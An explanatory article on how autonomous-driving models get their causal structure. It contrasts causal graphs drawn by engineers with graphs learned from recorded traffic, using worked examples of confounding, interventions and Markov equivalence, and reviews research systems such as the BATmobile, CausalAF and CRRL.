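# Causal structure in autonomous-driving models: hand-built by engineers or learned from observation

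## Causal graphs, and what it means to build or learn one

In autonomous driving, software controls a road vehicle, using readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners to choose its path and speed. The software has to respond to some of the objects around the vehicle and ignore most of the rest. It should slow down for a car braking ahead, for example, but usually not for a van parked on the verge. The causal structure of a driving model determines which things in a scene can change what the vehicle does, and which road users can change what the others do. In some systems, engineers wrote this structure down before the vehicle drove, while other systems learned it from recorded driving, in a form nobody can read directly. The parts of a scene that can make a car brake may therefore have been chosen by an engineer, an algorithm, the drivers whose recordings trained the model, or a mixture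 of these.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving models, classifies objects by whether they affect, or could soon affect, the ego vehicle (the one that the system drives). An object is active if its absence over the previous two seconds would have changed the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if a single physically possible move within half a second could make it active. In one example, the ego vehicle approaches a green light, with a pedestrian standing by the crosswalk and a parked car on the right shoulder. The light is active because the ego vehicle proceeds on account of it. The pedestrian is dormant because they don't constrain the vehicle now but would if they stepped into the road. The parked car is a distractor. Nobody can rerun a recorded drive with an object removed, so every such label depends on some model of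 what would have happened.

### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

Such a model is usually a causal graph, a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses graphs in which no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Two merging drivers react to each other, so a graph with only one speed node per car would contain a loop. Giving each car a separate node for each moment removes the loop, because car A's speed at one moment affects car B's speed a fraction of a second later, which in turn affects car A's later speed.

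*Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) explains that an arrow means only that a direct influence is possible, and that the information lies in the missing arrows. An engineer who draws no arrow from the parked van to the ego vehicle's speed is claiming that the van has no direct effect on that speed.

A structural causal model consists of a causal graph and, for each variable, a function that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise represents everything the modeller left out. An intervention, written do(X), sets the variable X from outside. The modeller replaces the function for X with the chosen value and leaves every other function unchanged. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in an observed case had something been different. To compute one, the modeller infers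 the noise from the observed case, makes the change, and runs the model again with the same noise. A confounder is a common cause that makes two variables move together even when neither affects the other.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on three levels, association, intervention and counterfactuals, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) describe in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* as seeing, doing and imagining. At the junction above, a question of association is "What tends to be true when the ego vehicle proceeds?" A question of intervention is "What would the vehicle do if the light turned red?" A counterfactual question is "Given that the vehicle proceeded, would it still have done so if the light had been red?" Data on a lower level do not in general settle a question on a higher one, as a small calculation can show.

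### One traffic light, two cars

Suppose a traffic light is red 30% of the time. Cars A and B approach it from opposite directions, and both see the same colour. Each brakes with probability 0.9 on red and 0.1 on green, independently of the other given the light's colour. The causal graph has an arrow from the light to A and another from the light to B, but none between the cars.

How likely is A to brake, given that an observer sees B brake?

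- P(B brakes) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34
- P(both brake) = 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.243 + 0.007 = 0.25
- P(A brakes | B brakes) = 0.25 / 0.34 ≈ 0.74

B's braking is evidence about the light. It raises the probability of red from 0.30 to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79, and A probably brakes on red. Now suppose that something forces B to brake whatever the light shows. The arrow from the light to B disappears, B's braking carries no news about the light, and the probability of red stays at 0.30:

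- P(A brakes | do(B brakes)) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

This is simply the rate at which A brakes anyway, as it should be, since B has no effect on A.

Suppose B is the ego vehicle, and its planner (the part of the system that chooses path and speed) is evaluating whether to brake and then turn across A's lane. If the planner uses the figure of 0.74 from recorded traffic, it will predict that A slows down about three times in four, when A will actually do so about one time in three. The prediction is too high because the planner in effect treats B's braking as a cause of A's slowing.

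The mistake is easy to correct because the light is visible. A brakes with probability 0.9 on red and 0.1 on green, whether B's braking is observed or forced. Averaging these probabilities, weighted by how often the light is normally red or green, gives 0.34 again. But this correction requires measuring the confounder. If a pedestrian hidden from the ego vehicle's cameras makes both A and a third car brake, the two cars' braking is correlated in the same way, and the planner can't average over the pedestrian's presence because it has no data on it.

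Real prediction software has a version of this problem. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) poses the planner's question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" and answers it with a network, trained on logged driving, that predicts one road user's path given another's. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, object that this uses observational data to answer a question about an intervention. Drivers in the recordings chose their paths in response to the cars around them. A driver pushes into a gap mostly when the other car is already giving way, so a network that is given the ego vehicle's whole future path will learn to associate pushing in with being let in.

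Tang and colleagues illustrate the danger with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car travels at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the robot would normally yield. Instead it accelerates hard. In the conditional forecast, the human always gives way and the cars never collide. When the same manoeuvre is imposed as an intervention, the human sometimes fails to yield, and otherwise begins to slow much later than forecast. Both cars follow a hand-written formula, so the simulation shows how the error arises but gives little indication of how large it is on real roads. With real recordings, Tang and colleagues could only check for a symptom of the error. Drivers cannot react to a later manoeuvre that has not been signalled, yet a published prediction network's forecasts for the first moments depended on what the ego vehicle did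 afterwards. They add that the conditional network will always score better on recorded traffic because the recordings contain no interventions, which is a problem for anyone choosing a model by its accuracy.

Answering counterfactual questions requires still more. Suppose the light was red and A braked. Would A have braked on green? In one model, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 represents everything else about A's driver, and A brakes on red if the number is below 0.9 and on green if it is below 0.1. Since A braked on red, the number was below 0.9, so the chance that it was also below 0.1, and that A would have braked on green, is one in nine. A second model differs only in that A brakes on green if the number is above 0.9. The braking rates are still 0.9 on red and 0.1 on green, so no amount of recorded driving and no experiment with the light could distinguish the two models,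 but in the second the chance that A would have braked on green is zero. This is why Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, say that structural causal models can answer counterfactual questions but graphs with only probabilities attached cannot.

### Four choices behind the word "learned"

The junction model was already specified, but in practice a person or a procedure has to determine four things before a structural causal model can compute anything.

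| Choice | At the junction | Made by hand | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | the light, A's braking, B's braking | an engineer lists them | a network extracts them from sensor data |
| Arrows | light → A, light → B | an engineer draws them | a causal discovery algorithm infers them from data |
| Functions | a braking probability for each colour | an engineer writes a formula | a flexible network takes the formula's place |
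| Parameters | 0.9 and 0.1 | an engineer sets the numbers | a fitting procedure estimates them from recordings |

The Intelligent Driver Model, the formula behind Tang and colleagues' two cars, is a good example of a mixture. It is also, according to Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, the most prominent of the rule-based methods for simulating traffic. In its common form it gives a following car's acceleration as

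a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (G / g)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like, g the gap to the car ahead and G the gap the driver wants, which grows with speed and with the rate of approach. The constant a is the greatest acceleration the driver will use. An analyst can fit a, v₀ and the constants inside G to thousands of hours of recorded traffic and truthfully call the result learned from data. Only the parameters are learned, though. People decided that speeds and gaps are the variables, that the car directly ahead matters while the one beyond it does not, and that the dependence has this particular shape.

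Some more elaborate methods combine automatic graph-building with human decisions. *CRRL* (2026), a framework for helping autonomous systems recover from trouble, builds its causal graph with the software package CausalNex. Constraints based on knowledge of driving limit which arrows the graph can contain, so people had already settled part of it. For *CausalDriveBench*, a language model drew a graph of each scene from camera images, overhead maps, and the positions and speeds of road users. Chembu and colleagues had specified the permitted types of node and arrow in advance, and 46% of the 3,189 valid graphs needed at least one correction from a human reviewer.

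The variables probably get the least scrutiny of the four choices. Schölkopf and colleagues observe that most work on causality starts from given variables, and that deciding what to measure implicitly relies on a good deal of prior knowledge. Learning variables, arrows and mechanisms together is possible in principle, but Kaddour and colleagues call it difficult without extensive supervision or domain knowledge.

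The far end is a large network in which every input can affect every output. As Koopmann and colleagues interpret arrows, this is a graph with no arrows missing, so the model doesn't rule out any influence. Training may shrink the parked van's influence almost to zero, depending on what the recordings happened to contain.

### A changed mix and a changed mechanism

All this would matter less if cars only met the conditions they were trained in. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, and it comes in two kinds that affect a causal model quite differently. The probabilities at the junction break up along the arrows of its graph:

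P(light, A, B) = P(light) × P(A | light) × P(B | light)

One kind of shift changes the mix of situations, as when the system moves to a city where the light is red half the time. Only the first factor changes. A model that predicts A's braking from the light is still right, at 0.9 and 0.1. A model that predicts it from B's braking learned 0.74, but the correct figure is now (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01) / 0.5 = 0.82. More rain is the same kind of shift, provided that the training data included rain and the response to it hasn't changed.

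The other kind changes a mechanism, which is the way an effect depends on its causes. Ice, for example, changes the effect of braking. A car's stopping distance is roughly v² / (2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g here is the acceleration of gravity. From 50 kilometres an hour, that is about 12 metres on a dry road with μ at 0.8, and about 25 metres at 0.4, the value at which Koopmann and colleagues start to call friction reduced. On ice, with μ at 0.1, it is nearly 100 metres. A model that learned the effect of braking only from dry roads will be badly wrong on ice, even if every arrow in its graph is correct.

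Whether a change counts as a new value of a variable or a change in the mechanism depends partly on which variables the model includes. If friction is one of them, ice gives it a rare value and the formula still holds, but if friction is left out, ice appears as a change in the mechanism. Whoever chooses the variables therefore also determines, usually without meaning to, which changes the model can handle without a new formula.

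Many researchers hope that only a few such changes happen at a time. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) states the hypothesis that shifts result from changes in only some of a causal model's mechanisms. If that is true, a developer can repair the affected parts and keep the others, whereas a model that does not follow the causal factors needs retuning as a whole, as *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) points out. This is still a hypothesis, and winter is a hard case for it, because in one afternoon snow can lower friction, cover lane markings, dirty cameras and make other drivers slower.

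### Where the structure sits in a driving system

In a modular system, separate components handle perception, prediction and planning, and each passes its results to the next in a form that people specified, such as boxes around vehicles and their expected paths. Chen and colleagues note that the planner is most commonly a set of rules. This makes the causal structure relatively easy to find. A rule that uses the distance to the car ahead is an arrow in the causal graph, and anything for which perception has no category cannot influence the planner. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* that hand-made interfaces often fail in rare or complicated scenes and that perception errors carry through to later components.

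An end-to-end model is a network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving path. Developers often train it by imitation learning, in which it learns to reproduce the recorded actions of expert drivers. Nobody draws the arrows of a causal graph, so any causal structure is in the network's weights. The network may rely on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it, a fault that researchers call causal confusion. An end-to-end model need not be opaque, however. Chen and colleagues stress that it can still produce intermediate results, such as detected objects. When it does, its designers have chosen some of the variables.

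A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end model built on a language model, and it can output text, such as reasons for its actions. Its causal structure could be in that text, in the human labels used to train it to write the text, or in weights that have little to do with either. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) counts the lack of language in earlier end-to-end models as a handicap because it leaves no principled way to inspect their reasoning. Written reasons allow such inspection only to the extent that they are linked to the car's movement. Hu and colleagues also describe dual systems, in which the language model passes advice or an intention to a separate planner that may have explicit rules of its own.

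Systems on the road do not fit neatly into these categories. Understanding AI reports in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that Tesla scrapped its old code for an end-to-end design. The article also argues that the popular view of Waymo's system as a collection of handwritten rules is at least greatly exaggerated. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned numerical codes alongside explicit objects and road elements. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) favours a few large models because they let the data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. The same post says a separate onboard layer must check every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. In Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*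 (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. He has a commercial interest in that claim, and none of these accounts is detailed enough for an outsider to trace what can make the car brake.

Outsiders therefore depend on tests. An open-loop test compares the path a model predicts with the one in a recording. It needs no simulator and uses real traffic, but Chen and colleagues point out that it penalises sensible manoeuvres the recorded driver did not choose, and that it cannot show whether the model recovers after drifting off course. Waymo likens it to stepping into a video replay, where the other cars move but don't react to what you do. In a closed-loop test, the model drives and its actions affect what happens next.

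At the traffic light, the planner that models its own braking as slowing the oncoming car, A, would do well on an open-loop test, since the two cars mostly brake together in the recordings. In a closed-loop test where A responds to the light, the planner would brake on green and begin its turn while A kept coming. But simulated drivers follow either written rules or models fitted to recorded traffic. If their designer had used the figure of 0.74, A would brake for the ego vehicle about three times in four, and the test would mostly fail to reveal the planner's mistake.

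## Causal graphs drawn by engineers

The most direct way to give a driving system causal structure is for an engineer to draw it. The engineer chooses the variables, draws the arrows between them based on what people know about roads and vehicles, writes or fits a function for each variable, and then queries the finished model. Only the functions need data, and some builders write those from physics instead.

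An engineer might want to know whether braking early when the car ahead slows down reduces the risk of a near miss. They might choose three yes-or-no variables: whether the road is wet, whether the driver brakes early, and whether a near miss follows. An arrow runs from the wet road to early braking because drivers take more care in the rain. Another runs from the wet road to near misses because stopping takes longer, and a third runs from early braking to near misses.

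For the functions, suppose that recordings give the following figures, which are invented for the example. The road is wet 30% of the time. Drivers brake early in 80% of cases on a wet road and 20% on a dry one. The risk of a near miss depends on both:

| | Driver brakes early | Driver brakes late |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 1% | 2% |
| Wet road | 10% | 20% |

To find out what would happen if every driver braked early, the engineer removes the arrow from the wet road to braking, sets braking to "early", and averages over the weather:

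- P(near miss | do(early)) = 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.037
- P(near miss | do(late)) = 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.074

Braking early halves the risk.

### The BATmobile

Researchers were already building driving systems around graphs in the 1990s. *The BATmobile* (Forbes, Huang and colleagues, 1995) describes a simulated "Bayesian Automated Taxi" that drives using dynamic probabilistic networks, now usually called dynamic Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a graph without loops in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows leading into it. A dynamic one repeats the same variables at each moment, with arrows from one moment to the next. Engineers tend to draw the arrows from cause to effect because this makes the tables easier to fill in, though a network can give the right probabilities without causal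 arrows. The structure of the BATmobile's network was made by hand, as most were at the time.

Such a network represents the state of the road separately from the sensor readings. Suppose a radar has been tracking a car ahead and then stops detecting it. If the car has a one in a thousand chance of leaving the lane within a tenth of a second, and the radar has a one in fifty chance of missing a car that is there, the probability that the car is still there is about 95%. A system that assumed the lane was empty because the radar detected nothing might speed up.

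Forbes and colleagues claim that their design soundly handles noisy and failed sensors, and uncertainty about other drivers and the effects of the taxi's own actions. The design is decision-theoretic, meaning it weighs each action's possible outcomes by how likely and desirable they are. The taxi handled a variety of difficult situations, but only in simulation. Oza, in *Probabilistic Models of Driver Behavior*, proposed adding networks that predict what other drivers will do, so that the BATmobile could respond in advance. Later, *Situation Assessment in Tactical Lane Change Behavior Planning for Automated Vehicles* used a dynamic Bayesian network to judge whether a lane change is possible and worthwhile, and reported tests in real traffic.

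### A whole vehicle as a structural causal model

*Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (Howard and Kunze, 2024) represents an entire vehicle as a structural causal model, mainly to analyse events afterwards, such as whose decision led to a crash. Howard and Kunze designed the arrows and equations from established knowledge of vehicle motion, control systems and planning, having found in earlier work that driving data can be unsuitable for causal discovery. The only data in the model are the recorded movements it is used to explain.

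The model of each vehicle is a chain of parts. A planner sets goals, such as a speed to reach by a certain time. A controller turns the goals into motor torque and steering, and a mechanical model of a front-wheel-drive car turns those into movement. Another component places the car in an environment shared with others and has one link for each road user the car interacts with. One driver's decision can therefore affect another car only through the first car's movement.

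With a separate node for each moment, a conventional graph of a ten-second scene at 25 steps a second needs 250 copies of every variable. Howard and Kunze keep a single copy and add a variable that refers to the previous step. To compute the current speed, the model moves its clock back one step, finds the speed at that moment, moves the clock forward again and adds the change:

v(t) = v(t − δ) + a(t) × δ

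where v is speed, a is acceleration and δ is the length of a step. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared loses 0.2 metres per second in each step of 0.04 seconds. Finding the earlier speed may require the one before it, so the calculation works backwards until it reaches a value the model has stored. On paper this looks like a loop from speed to itself, but each trip round the loop goes back a step in time, so nothing causes itself. Howard and Kunze prove that reasoning methods designed for the conventional graph also work on this one.

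The model also handles vehicles entering and leaving the scene, using inputs that work like electrical sockets. An empty socket takes its value from a probability distribution. When another car appears, its model plugs in and supplies the value until it is unplugged. Another kind of variable switches from one input to another at a set time. It can add a car at the right moment, or let a scene follow the recording up to a driver's decision and then diverge, as a counterfactual requires.

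Adding a new car to Howard and Kunze's model changes its equations, while many methods of causal reasoning assume that the equations stay the same over time. Howard and Kunze prove that the model can satisfy a weaker condition, in which its latest version is accurate for every earlier moment. That is enough for investigating a crash, but predictions about the future carry the usual risks of extrapolation.

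Howard and Kunze's example starts from highD, a set of vehicle tracks that drones recorded above German motorways. They altered one driver's actions to produce a collision, in which a car merges into a lane after another car there has begun to brake. They then reran the scene, changing each driver's decision in turn. The crash did not happen without the merge, but if the other car had not braked, it would have hit a different vehicle. Howard and Kunze conclude that the merging driver appears more culpable, at least in terms of decisions, and leave legal blame to be settled by local law and the circumstances. Reaction times help keep loops out of the analysis, because the tracks have a point every 40 milliseconds and people take about 220 milliseconds to react, so an action and the response to it never fall in the same step.

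This is the "but-for" test of criminal law, under which an action is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The result here depends on how the engineer defines the harm. If the harm is any crash, the braking made no difference, because there would have been one anyway. If it is the crash between these two cars, the braking was as necessary as the merge. The test also fails when two drivers each do enough to cause a crash alone, because the crash would still happen if either action were removed, so neither counts as a cause. Philosophers have more elaborate definitions for such cases, but Howard and Kunze use the simple one. They show that the model can produce a verdict, using a single scene and a crash they made themselves. It is still unknown whether its verdicts would agree with those of accident investigators.

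### Graphs of dangerous situations

Koopmann and colleagues use expert graphs at an earlier stage, when engineers are deciding where and how a driving system may operate. They call a situation critical when the combined risk to everyone in it is high. An analyst starts with a factor that seems to accompany danger, such as low friction between tyre and road. The analyst then draws a graph of its causes, including weather, temperature and tyres, and its effect on some measure of danger.

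The measure for friction is the larger of two "threat numbers", one for braking and one for steering. Each compares what a manoeuvre demands with what the car can deliver. A car that has to slow at 4 metres per second squared needs about half the available braking when the coefficient of friction is 0.8, and slightly more than is available when it is 0.4.

The analyst then uses data to check whether the causes in the graph account for how often friction is low, and whether low friction accounts for the danger measured. The analyst also estimates how large the effect of low friction is and how much a proposed safety rule would reduce the danger. If low friction has only a small effect, the analyst drops it as a factor.

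This process could produce a rule that forbids the system to drive when at least 10 millimetres of rain or snow falls per hour and the temperature is at or below freezing. Koopmann and colleagues compare it with a rule that the car must always stay five metres from other road users. That rule would also lower the threat numbers on average, but it does nothing for a car sliding on an empty icy road, and it wastes space beside parked cars. They argue that engineers can use the graph to see why a rule works and therefore where it will work. However, the graph predicts the effect of changing the weather, while the weather rule selects the days on which the car drives. The two effects match only if wet, freezing days don't differ from other days in further ways that matter, such as being darker.

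In *CausalAF*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured what a hand-drawn graph contributes. They built a generator of dangerous traffic scenes for testing driving systems and gave it a graph for each of three types of scene. In one, a pedestrian crosses in front of a self-driving car while a parked vehicle blocks the view. A parked vehicle usually has no effect on how a car should drive, but in this scene it causes the crash. The graph has an arrow from the parked vehicle to the self-driving car, and arrows from the car and the pedestrian to the collision. Other nearby vehicles have no arrows.

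A neural network builds each scene one object at a time, and two masks make it follow the graph. The first prevents the network from placing an object before its causes. The second hides everything except an object's causes while the network sets that object's position and motion relative to others. The network learns by trial and error in a simple two-dimensional simulator, where it receives a reward when something comes very close to the self-driving car. People chose the graph's variables and arrows, and the network learned the rest from simulated trials rather than recorded traffic.

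With both masks, the generated scenes led to a collision 98% of the time at an intersection, 83% at the pedestrian crossing and 91% on the highway. Without the masks, the same network's rates were 29%, 35% and 53%. Some of that gap may be noise, since the reported spread around the lower rates is as much as ±0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rival generator that also uses the scene's structure reached 63%, 69% and 85%, so the graph's advantage over it on the highway was small. Adding irrelevant vehicles made the unmasked network worse but hardly affected the masked one.

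The scenes were also useful for training. A simulated driver trained on ordinary traffic crashed in 91% of the intersection scenes that CausalAF produced, while one trained on CausalAF's scenes crashed in 8%. On the rival generator's scenes, the first driver crashed in 57% and the second in 3%.

Ding and colleagues did not test a wrong graph, such as one with a missing or reversed arrow. The unmasked network amounts to a graph in which every object can affect every other, so the comparison shows only that leaving out irrelevant arrows helps. They also offer a theorem that a graph closer to the truth will produce more collisions, but it covers only one unnecessary arrow and assumes that each object's part of the scene is generated better when its causes are closer to the true ones. The graphs in these experiments were bound to be nearly right, because the simulated car brakes for anything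 its radar detects and so crashes only when something blocks the radar. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the graph is correct, which may not hold in more complicated scenes.

### Planning and recovery with a given graph

Many robots that plan under uncertainty use a partially observable Markov decision process. The robot keeps probabilities for the things it cannot see, simulates the results of each possible action, and picks the action with the best expected outcome. A hidden confounder in the robot's data will bias those simulations, the same problem that the planner at the traffic light had in the previous section.

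CAR-DESPOT, a planner that Cannizzaro and Kunze published in 2023, addresses this by adding a causal model of the robot's domain. Baldo, Castri and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* that the planner learned some of the model's parameters from data in advance and that its plans withstood the bias. Howard and Kunze note that the work covers only a single agent in a simple grid world. It therefore leaves out the interaction between road users that makes driving hard.

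*CRRL*, the recovery framework that combines expert constraints with data, is meant to free a simulated car that has crashed, stalled or left the road. The researchers chose the variables and grouped their values into coarse categories, such as four levels of speed. The graph covers two cars, with arrows from throttle to acceleration to speed, from speed and steering to collisions, and from each car's movement to collisions involving the other. The constraints can forbid some arrows and require others, but the paper doesn't list which arrows the experts fixed and which were learned from the driving logs.

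The probabilities certainly came from logs of the driving simulator CARLA. When the car is stuck, the model can estimate the chance of a collision for each way out. In the paper's example, reversing to the left has a 72% chance of a collision and reversing straight back has a 35% chance, so the car reverses straight. These are conditional probabilities, which the paper presents as an approximation to the effect of an intervention. The approximation is accurate only if the recorded state of the cars includes everything that influenced both the choice of manoeuvre and its result.

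The researchers retrained the driving policy with a bonus during recoveries for actions that the graph rated as safe. They then compared the retrained policy with the original. Both used the same simple recovery procedure, which tries a fixed list of manoeuvres in turn. At a T-junction, the original policy covered 9.5 metres on average and the retrained one 23.7. Using the graph to choose manoeuvres during recovery, instead of the fixed list, added almost nothing.

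The improvement may not come from the graph. The retrained policy had trained with the recovery procedure and the original had not, and the paper acknowledges that this alone might explain the gain. A third policy, trained with the recovery procedure but without the graph, would have shown whether the graph helped. The experiment used one map and 20 runs per condition. Cars using the retrained policy with the recovery procedure had 2.5 to 7 times as many collisions as cars using the original policy without it.

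### What a drawn graph offers and what it can hide

An advantage of an engineer's graph is that other people can read it. A reviewer who thinks a parked van can matter can see that its arrow is missing and object before the car drives. Engineers can also use the graph to work out the effects of interventions, such as making every driver brake early.

A model built on an engineer's graph also needs less data. A complete table of probabilities for ten yes-or-no variables has 1,023 independent entries. If the graph gives each variable at most two direct causes, 40 are enough, because each variable needs one probability for each of at most four combinations of its causes. This reduction comes entirely from the arrows the engineer left out, which are also the source of the model's main weakness.

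Go back to the braking graph and delete the arrow from the wet road to near misses. The engineer has forgotten that stopping takes longer in the wet. Near misses now depend only on braking, so the engineer fits one risk for early braking and one for late, using the same recordings:

- P(near miss | early) = (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.01) / 0.38 ≈ 0.067
- P(near miss | late) = (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.02) / 0.62 ≈ 0.037

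The divisors, 0.38 and 0.62, are the shares of early and late braking. According to this model, braking early nearly doubles the risk, when it actually halves it. Most early braking in the recordings took place on wet roads, and without the arrow, the model attributes the danger of wet roads to early braking.

The mistake can't be detected from the model's output, because the model reproduces the overall rate of near misses, 4.9%, and the recorded rates after early and late braking. More recordings would make the wrong figures more precise without correcting them.

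Baldo and colleagues found a reversal of this kind with a simulated robot in a corridor. The robot can flash a light to ask pedestrians to step aside, and they tested whether flashing helps it get through. Suitcases sometimes block the way, which makes the robot more likely to flash and less likely to succeed. The researchers took the graph's arrows from mechanisms they had programmed into the simulation and estimated the probabilities from 100 runs. The robot succeeded in 63% of runs when it flashed and 84% when it didn't, so flashing appeared to lower the success rate by 21 percentage points. After accounting for the suitcases, they estimated that flashing raised the success rate by 6 points.

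The direction of the bias is clear, but the estimated benefit is uncertain. When suitcases were in the way, the robot succeeded in 5 of 19 runs with the light and 1 of 10 without it. Two more successes among those ten would have reduced the estimated benefit almost to zero. A graph reduces the amount of data needed, but even when the graph is correct, an important comparison may depend on only a few runs.

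### How builders check their graphs

Engineers can check a graph for these mistakes if they have recorded the relevant variables, because a missing arrow implies a pattern that should appear in the data. The faulty braking graph implies that, among drivers who brake early, near misses are equally common on wet and dry roads. In the recordings, the rates are 10% on wet roads and 1% on dry roads, so a simple comparison would expose the error. Given enough data, engineers can test every missing arrow this way if they have recorded every variable in the graph and there are no hidden confounders.

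Arrows that point the wrong way are harder to detect. In the original braking graph, an arrow connects every pair of the three variables, and a graph that connected them in a different order would fit the recordings equally well. Here we can tell the direction from the timing, because the road was wet before the driver braked.

When in doubt, an engineer can include the arrow. If an extra arrow points in the right direction, the data can still show that its effect is close to zero, but the model can't learn an effect whose arrow the engineer left out. Extra arrows can require considerably more data, as CausalAF's unmasked network showed.

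Engineers can also change the graph and see whether the answer changes. Baldo and colleagues added an arrow from the crowding before the robot's decision to the crowding afterwards, and the estimated benefit of flashing rose from 6 points to 11. They also ran a discovery algorithm on their data, after specifying which variables came first and last. They report that the arrows it found included five of their original six and the added one. This is reassuring about the arrows, but both checks used the same six variables.

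A variable that nobody recorded needs a different check. Suppose the engineer has no data on wet roads and sees only that near misses are 1.8 times as common after early braking. A standard result in epidemiology says that a hidden condition can explain all of that difference only if it is at least 1.8 times as common among early brakings as among late ones and also raises the risk at least 1.8 times. The engineer can then ask whether any such condition is plausible. In the example, wet roads exceed both thresholds, since they are about 6.5 times as common among early brakings and multiply the risk by ten. The calculation shows how strong a hidden cause would have to be, but somebody who knows about driving still has to identify rain as a possible cause.

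Expert review is meant to catch errors in a causal graph. Koopmann and colleagues' procedure requires analysts to check that a graph's assumptions are plausible before using it, and they propose numerical measures of how well the graph accounts for the data. Reviewers for *CausalDriveBench* corrected nearly half of the graphs that a language model had drawn. However, reviewers can spot a wrong arrow more easily than a missing cause, especially if they learned about traffic from the same textbooks and crash reports as the engineer who drew the graph.

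## Learning a causal graph from recorded traffic

Causal discovery algorithms infer the arrows of a causal graph from data, so in principle they could find an arrow that engineers and reviewers missed, if the variables it connects were recorded. Recorded traffic is plentiful, but it only shows which events occur together, and several causal graphs can fit the same pattern. An algorithm needs assumptions about how traffic works to choose among them, and the reliability of its choice depends on how well those assumptions match real drivers' behavior.

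### Different graphs, identical data

Suppose a dataset covers many short clips of traffic and records whether each of three cars, X, Y and Z, braked. Each car brakes in half of the clips. X and Y do the same thing, both braking or both not braking, in 90% of clips, and so do Y and Z. For anyone who already knows what Y did, learning what X did gives no further information about Z. Three graphs fit these facts:

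- X → Y → Z, in which Y responds to X, and Z responds to Y
- X ← Y ← Z, in which Y responds to Z, and X responds to Y
- X ← Y → Z, in which X and Z both respond to Y

Under the first graph, the probability that all three cars brake is P(X) × P(Y | X) × P(Z | Y) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. The second graph also gives 0.405, as does the third, where the probability is P(Y) × P(X | Y) × P(Z | Y). The other seven combinations of braking and not braking also have the same probability under each graph, so no amount of recorded traffic can distinguish the three graphs.

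Graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, which fall into 11 equivalence classes. Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues (2024) write in *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* that discovery algorithms are inherently limited to identifying a graph only up to its equivalence class, unless they make further assumptions.

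The choice of graph matters when someone intervenes. Suppose Y is the ego vehicle and its planner is evaluating whether to brake. Under the first graph, forcing Y to brake raises Z's probability of braking to 90% and leaves X's at 50%. Under the second, it raises X's to 90% and leaves Z's at 50%. Under the third, it raises both to 90%.

The graph X → Y ← Z is not equivalent to the others because it implies that X and Z brake independently. Both would then brake in 25% of clips, but in these data both brake in 41%. Two unlinked causes and their common effect form a collider, and an algorithm can infer the direction of a collider's arrows from independences alone.

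The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or given some of the others. Here it removes the link between X and Z, because they are independent given Y. It then looks for colliders, finds none, and returns the links X–Y and Y–Z without arrowheads.

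### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Even that incomplete answer depends on assumptions. *Complex Dynamics in Psychological Data* (2025), a study of psychological symptoms, lists them. The causal Markov condition means that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. Faithfulness is roughly the converse, that every independence in the data comes from an arrow missing from the graph. Causal sufficiency means that no hidden common cause affects two of the recorded variables.

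Traffic can violate faithfulness when a control system works well. Suppose adaptive cruise control holds the gap to the car ahead at 30 metres. The lead car's speed and the follower's speed both affect the gap, but their effects cancel, so the recorded gap is uncorrelated with the lead car's speed. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness would conclude that the lead car's speed has no effect on the gap. Real controllers are less exact, but the better they are, the weaker the correlation.

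If two cars brake for a traffic light that is missing from the dataset, an algorithm that assumes causal sufficiency (no hidden common causes) will probably link the cars. The FCI algorithm and its time-series version, tsFCI, drop this assumption and can mark a possible hidden common cause with a double-headed arrow.

Time order can settle the direction of an arrow when independence tests leave it open. If X's braking at one moment predicts Y's braking half a second later, the arrow cannot point from Y to X. But time order does not rule out a hidden cause. If X is closer to the missing traffic light and brakes first, X will look like the cause of Y's braking. Samples also have to be frequent enough to show which car braked first. At one sample per second, a driver's half-second reaction can fall between two samples, so both cars appear to brake at the same time.

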